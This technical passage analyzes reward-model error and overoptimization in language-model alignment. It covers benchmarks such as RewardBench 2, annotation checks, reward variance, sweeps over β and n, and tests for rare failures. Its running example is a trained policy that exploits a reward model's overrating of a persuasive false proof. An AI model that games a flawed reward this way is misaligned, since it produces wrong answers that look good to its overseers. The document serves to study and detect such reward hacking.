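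The paper uses the bound to argue for averaging the scores of k reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average zero on every response, the expected loss shrinks like 1/√k. But models trained on the same comparisons may share errors. If every model overrates the false proof by 2, their average score for it is also 2 too high. The paper leaves such systematic bias to future work.

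It also attributes reward error to Bradley–Terry training, because comparisons don't record how much better one response is. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with each other and refusals only with each other. Adding the same constant to every helpful answer's reward then leaves the loss unchanged, so the error can be arbitrarily large. This problem is real, but comparisons between the two groups would fix it, and under Bradley–Terry, repeated votes on the same pair do show how much better one response is.

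### What a finite sample misses

A developer can calculate the gain in learned reward from reference samples and reward-model scores alone. Calculating the gain in true reward also requires a true-reward label for each sample, and developers use a reward model because they lack those labels. The labels must be absolute scores, or at least comparisons that link all the samples.

Even with perfect labels, rare responses dominate the averages at small β. Suppose we draw 100 responses in the example and 60 of them are correct. At β = 0.25, the estimates depend almost entirely on how many times D appears:

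| Times D appears | Probability | Estimated gain in learned reward | Estimated gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.00 | −0.25 |

More than a third of the time, the calculation predicts a large improvement in true reward when the policy would get worse. This error can't be detected from the sample, because the learned and true rewards agree on every response in it.

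The coverage coefficient C(π̂) determines the sampling error. As a rule of thumb, n reference samples are about as informative as n/C(π̂) samples from the aligned policy. At β = 0.25, C(π̂) is 22.9, so 100 reference samples are about as informative as four from the aligned policy. The standard error of the estimated gain in true reward is about 0.24 with 100 reference samples and 0.024 with 10,000.

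Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that estimates from 10 or 100 samples per prompt are too low and stop at too small a KL divergence. They stop early because reweighting n samples cannot give an estimated divergence above log n, which is 4.6 for 100 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. The largest estimated divergence on the safety task, 9.14, is close to the limit for 10,000 samples.

They consider about 1,000 samples sufficient because the curves for 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincide over most of the range. But the curves could also agree if a response were too rare to appear in either sample. If D had a reference probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples would miss it 99 percent of the time. At β = 0.075, both curves would then show a true reward of almost 1, while the KL-regularized optimum would give the false proof about half the time.

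## Checking the assumptions on a real model

Most quantities in the guarantees depend on the true reward, which nobody observes in full. Developers can estimate some of them from sampled responses and human labels. One bad result can rule out a guarantee for a particular model, but these tests can't prove that a guarantee holds because they cover only the sampled responses.

### Prompts with several right answers

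To find out how a reward model treats ties, a developer needs prompts with a known list of right answers and some wrong ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, provide 102 such prompts in a subset called Ties. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks:

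- **Accuracy.** Every right answer must score higher than every wrong answer.
- **Margin.** The gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

A best-response guarantee needs the first check to pass, because the top-ranked answer is then correct. Malik and colleagues justify the second check by its effect on training, which should push the model toward correct answers more strongly than it pushes it toward one correct answer over the others.

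The KL-regularized optimum makes this precise. Let s be the spread in learned reward among the right answers, and g the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Choosing β so that every wrong answer becomes at least F times less likely relative to every right one requires exp(g/β) = F. The same β changes the ratio between two right answers by up to

exp(s/β) = F^(s/g).

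If s equals g, a thousandfold reduction in wrong answers can also make one right answer a thousand times more likely relative to another. At s/g = 0.9, which passes the margin check, the factor is about 500. Calculating s/g for each prompt is therefore more useful than counting passes. With the earlier scores of 1.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, s/g is 0.22 and the factor is 4.6. Even a tiny spread matters for best-of-n, because it picks the highest-scoring response.

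The result also depends on which wrong answers are in the test. The reward model in the four-response example passes both checks if "27" is the only wrong answer, but fails both if the test includes D, the false proof. Developers should therefore take wrong answers from the policy they plan to train, including its most persuasive ones.

These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published in 2025:

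| Reward model or judge | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average is more than nine points behind the leader on Ties. Scores depend heavily on training data. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. All these scores predate the newest judges. Stanford AIMS Lab's undated *Reward Modeling* page lists 188 test subjects for the whole benchmark and marks it as not saturated.

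A high Ties score doesn't show that the aligned model will give varied answers. Malik and colleagues found that Ties correlated less with performance on other tasks than most of their other subsets did, and they note that none of those tasks directly tests this skill.

### Evaluations that require a winner

Several evaluations from 2026 omit the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 or score it differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks a judge to select the single best response. The Ties subset doesn't fit that format, so the paper drops it and keeps the other 1,763 cases. *VERA* (2026) keeps the subset but scores it by which response the judge selects, and warns that the result isn't comparable with published Ties scores. An average labelled "RewardBench 2" may therefore not measure how much scores vary among right answers.

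*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) counts it as a failure when a judge declares a tie. That is reasonable if one response is better, but it would penalize the correct verdict on A and B. In *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), the starting instructions for a RewardBench 2 judge tell it to keep the scores of correct answers close together. This may improve the judge, but its Ties score then applies to the judge with those instructions, so the developer would have to use them in training too.

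Ties also occur in questions that are supposed to have one right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious RewardBench 2 labels and found two reasonable recipes for Big Mac sauce, only one of which the benchmark counts as correct. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for text and images, avoids such cases by using pairs on which human experts strongly agree, but it therefore can't measure how a judge handles responses that people consider equally good.

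### Repeated annotation

Neither a single label per pair nor an overall agreement rate is enough to tell a tie from a mistake. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63 percent between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. That rate would result if every pair had a better response and each annotator picked it 75.5 percent of the time. It would also result if annotators always agreed on 26 percent of pairs and chose at random on the other 74 percent.

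Ten votes per pair would distinguish the two situations. Annotators would be unanimous on about 6 percent of pairs in the first and 26 percent in the second. They would split 6–4 or closer on 21 percent of pairs in the first and 49 percent in the second. If annotators split almost evenly on a large share of pairs, theorems that assume one response is best by a clear margin probably don't apply to the prompts for those pairs.

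To tell a tie from a population with divided preferences, the developer can ask the same people again some days later, with the order of the responses reversed. Indifferent people will choose the same response about half the time, while people with a firm preference will usually do so.

The developer can estimate the rate of careless errors from pairs with an obvious answer, such as "23" against "27". If annotators get 10 percent of those wrong at random, someone with a firm preference who sees the same pair twice will make the same choice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. When annotators split evenly on a pair, a repeat rate near 50 percent suggests a tie, and one near 82 percent suggests a divided population. If the population is divided, a guarantee stated for a single true reward bounds the loss for an average that may describe few of the annotators. The repeat rate alone can't distinguish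 indifference from feeling torn, so annotators also need a way to report which one applies.

The same votes can also test the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the reward gap between a first and third response to equal the sum of the gaps between the first and second and between the second and third. If 73 percent of people prefer the first response to the second, and 73 percent prefer the second to the third, then 88 percent should prefer the first to the third. If the measured share were far from 88 percent, that would undermine every bound that relies on the model, including the data requirements for χPO.

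All this is expensive, so it makes sense to choose the pairs carefully. Wang and colleagues train a reward model that produces a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. They report that its distributions have more separate peaks where repeated human annotations disagree more. A developer could use such a model to select pairs for further annotation.

### Why pairwise accuracy is not enough

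Most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy, the share of comparisons that the reward model orders correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. If we draw pairs from the reference policy and skip identical responses, the example's reward model orders 97 percent of them correctly. If we instead count each of the six possible pairs once, it orders only three correctly, because it gets every pair containing D wrong. Despite the 97 percent accuracy, the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.1 nearly always gives the false proof.

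Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can make a perfectly accurate reward model almost useless for training. They study *reward variance*, which is the variance of r̂ over responses drawn from the policy. In the simplest case, where a softmax policy has one adjustable parameter per response and there is no KL penalty, the gradient for response y is

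π(y) × (r̂(y) − average of r̂ under π).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same learned reward, the second factor is close to zero for them. The first factor is close to zero for every other response. So the gradient nearly vanishes, even if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly.

A small gradient could in principle grow quickly during training. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. Three results follow, all for exact gradients and very small steps:

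1. The time for expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over training prompts. This holds for both learned and true reward, and for any standard language-model architecture.
2. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the increase in true reward arbitrarily slow. Another reward model that orders at most a share 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible responses, achieves the same increase in time of order 1/π(y′). Here y′ is a response whose true reward is far enough above the policy's average.
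3. Two reward models can exchange places, so that each trains quickly from some initial policies and arbitrarily slowly from others.

The last two proofs assume a policy with a separate parameter for every response. The second result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the inaccurate reward model scores y′ much higher than everything else. It is therefore wrong about nearly every pair but right about a response that matters.

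To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B against several imperfect ones. They varied how many of each reward model's training prompts had comparisons between the policy's own responses instead of responses from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing the order. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured:

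| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps raised true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect models and sometimes fell.

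After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement. Their set included the deliberately flattened model, which is perfectly accurate but leads to slow training.

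High variance isn't useful if the reward model separates responses in the wrong way. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward for every initial policy, but it did not produce the largest gain in true reward because its accuracy was low. Low variance is appropriate when a policy's likely responses are all equally good, since a reward model should then score them about the same, as the Ties subset requires.

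So reward variance needs to be compared with human labels. A developer can sample several responses per training prompt from the initial policy, score them with the reward model, and have people judge the quality of a subset. If the scores vary little on prompts where people see clear differences, training may not get near the KL-regularized optimum in a reasonable time, even if the guarantees for that optimum still hold.

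Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use gradients. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its rewards are.

### Which tests predict the aligned model's quality

Larger experiments show this difference between training and selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. The correlation may be lower for a strong generator, because Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one after finding that stronger ones produced too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter much.

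They also used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, same model family and prompts as the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, same family and prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
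| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies reward models that are bad enough to ruin training. Among the nine good ones, its scores do not predict the PPO results, and the correlation is slightly negative (about −0.26). The models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy in training.

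Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins. The third theorem of Razin and colleagues suggests a possible mechanism, that a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, but nobody measured reward variance in the PPO experiment. Changing benchmarks wouldn't help much, because RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests across the 17 reward models, and those tests missed the same failures.

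Results from 2026 add two reasons to test the exact reward model or judge that training will use. Yue and colleagues raised the average of Qwen3-8B on the five remaining RewardBench 2 subsets from 57.0 to 70.5 percent by changing only its instructions, while rubrics that the model wrote for each prompt lowered the average to 50.6 percent. A score therefore applies only to the combination of model and judging prompt that was tested. In *VERA*, further training of an 8-billion-parameter judge improved its results on the five other subsets, but its accuracy on Safety fell from 81 to 50 percent, a loss that an average over subsets can hide.

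A relevant accuracy benchmark is decent evidence of how well a reward model will work for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark can rule out very poor reward models, but a short training run with the actual policy is much better evidence.

### Sweeping β or n

To test directly for overoptimization, a developer can run a sweep, applying increasing amounts of optimization against the reward model and having an independent judge score the output at each stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a large reward model as the true reward, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimized against the smaller ones with best-of-n and reinforcement learning. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

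They fitted the gain in true reward as d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). These are empirical fits, and a reward model with one severe error on a rare response may not follow them. The same pattern appears with newer models. Razin and colleagues saw true reward fall in long runs, and Huang and colleagues found losses when best-of-n used a weak reward model.

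For best-of-n, one batch of samples is enough for the whole sweep. Draw N responses from the reference policy and sort them from the lowest learned reward to the highest. If we then picked n of them at random, the i-th response would be the highest-scoring one with probability

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n).

Averaging the judge's scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the quality of best-of-n. N should be several times the largest n, because otherwise a few responses dominate the average. In the four-response example, the estimated curve rises without falling if the batch contains no D, so a smooth curve from a small batch is weak evidence.

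A sweep over β takes more work because each value needs its own policy, fresh responses from that policy, and a measurement of its KL divergence from the reference. The developer then compares learned and judged reward as the divergence grows. If judged reward falls while learned reward rises, a guarantee based on the average error under π_ref is no longer very informative about the policy at that divergence. Distinguishing a win rate of 60 percent from one of 55 percent at two standard errors takes about 800 judgements for each value of β.

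The trained policy also makes it easier to find the errors it exploits. People can sort its responses by π̂(y)/π_ref(y) and check the ones with the largest ratios. At β = 0.25 in the example, D would be at the top of the list, because training makes it 47 times as likely and makes no other response more likely. Nearly half of the policy's responses would be D.

### Predicting the result of training

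A full sweep over β may be too expensive if every point needs a training run. PoEM, the method from Hamidieh and colleagues that combines policies already trained on other rewards, offers a cheaper preview. Suppose policies π₁, …, π_k share a reference policy, and the new reward is a weighted sum of their rewards, with weights α₁, …, α_k. The new KL-regularized optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y) × ∏ᵢ (π_i(y)/π_ref(y))^(α_i).

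PoEM estimates the weights by regression on a small set of scored responses and combines the policies one token at a time, which only approximates combining them over whole responses. Multiplying every weight by γ has the same effect as replacing β by β/γ. In principle, a developer could try a range of γ values without any new training and send the outputs to a judge.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this mainly on small Qwen3 models. On mathematics problems, with a new reward that combined correctness and length, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of the policy trained with reinforcement learning, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. They also used policies trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter one. The prediction matched the gain in reward and was closer to the trained policy than a second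 training run was.

Predictions are less reliable if the new reward isn't a combination of the old ones. For those cases the method relies on a *coverage score*, which measures how much of the new reward's variation the combination explains. This score is unrelated to the coverage coefficient C(π). In tests with 50 held-out rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage.

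The dividing line was a score of 0.3 for two groups of policies. Every score in a third group was below 0.3, so the dividing line there was the median. In a fourth group, PoEM recovered more than half of the gain even though the scores were near zero. The score therefore ranks rewards within a group, but no single threshold suits every group.

Coverage measures average fit, so a good score can also hide a rare error. Suppose the only existing policy in the four-response example was trained on the true reward, and the developer wants to predict the result of training on the faulty learned one. On responses from the reference policy, the true reward explains 85 percent of the variation in the learned reward, so coverage looks excellent. At β = 0.1, PoEM would predict a policy that is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but actual training would produce one that is right 0.3 percent of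 the time. If the scored responses did not include D, coverage would be 100 percent.

Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a new reward may lead a policy to exploit rare responses outside the scored sample, and say they haven't tested whether PoEM predicts such failures. A low coverage score is a good reason to distrust the preview, but overoptimization is still possible when the score is high.

### Errors on responses nobody sampled

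If N independent samples contain no failure of a certain kind, such as a persuasive false proof, we can be 95 percent confident that the probability of such a failure under the sampled policy is at most about 3/N. A new policy that makes some responses more likely may fail this way more often. If it multiplies every response's probability by at most M, the limit becomes about 3M/N.

For best-of-5, M is at most 5, so 1,500 clean samples from the reference policy are enough to bound the failure rate at 1 percent. For the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1, with learned rewards between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 22,000, so the same bound would require 6.6 million clean samples. Sampling from the trained policy avoids the factor M, but the developer has to repeat the test whenever training changes the policy or users bring new kinds of prompts.

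More samples don't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the reward model. In the example, a judge who always accepted the false proof would mark best-of-100's answers correct almost every time, although only 37 percent of them are. But the judge doesn't have to be very good to reveal a problem. If it accepted the false proof half the time, measured accuracy would fall from 97 percent at n = 5 to 68 percent at n = 100. If it accepted the proof 90 percent of the time, measured accuracy would fall only from 99 to 94 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise.

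Shared faults are a realistic concern. Malik and colleagues compared reward models on responses from eight language models and found that each tended to rank responses from its own base model or model family higher than other reward models did. They also built the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2 from labels on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, discarding about 30 percent of the items. They spot-checked examples, but a response with a factual error that both models missed could still have been labeled correct.

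A judge from a different model family than the reward model, trained on different data, is less likely to miss the same errors. Developers can also plant known errors among the responses and measure how often the reward model and the judge both miss them, though this only tests for kinds of errors that someone has thought of.
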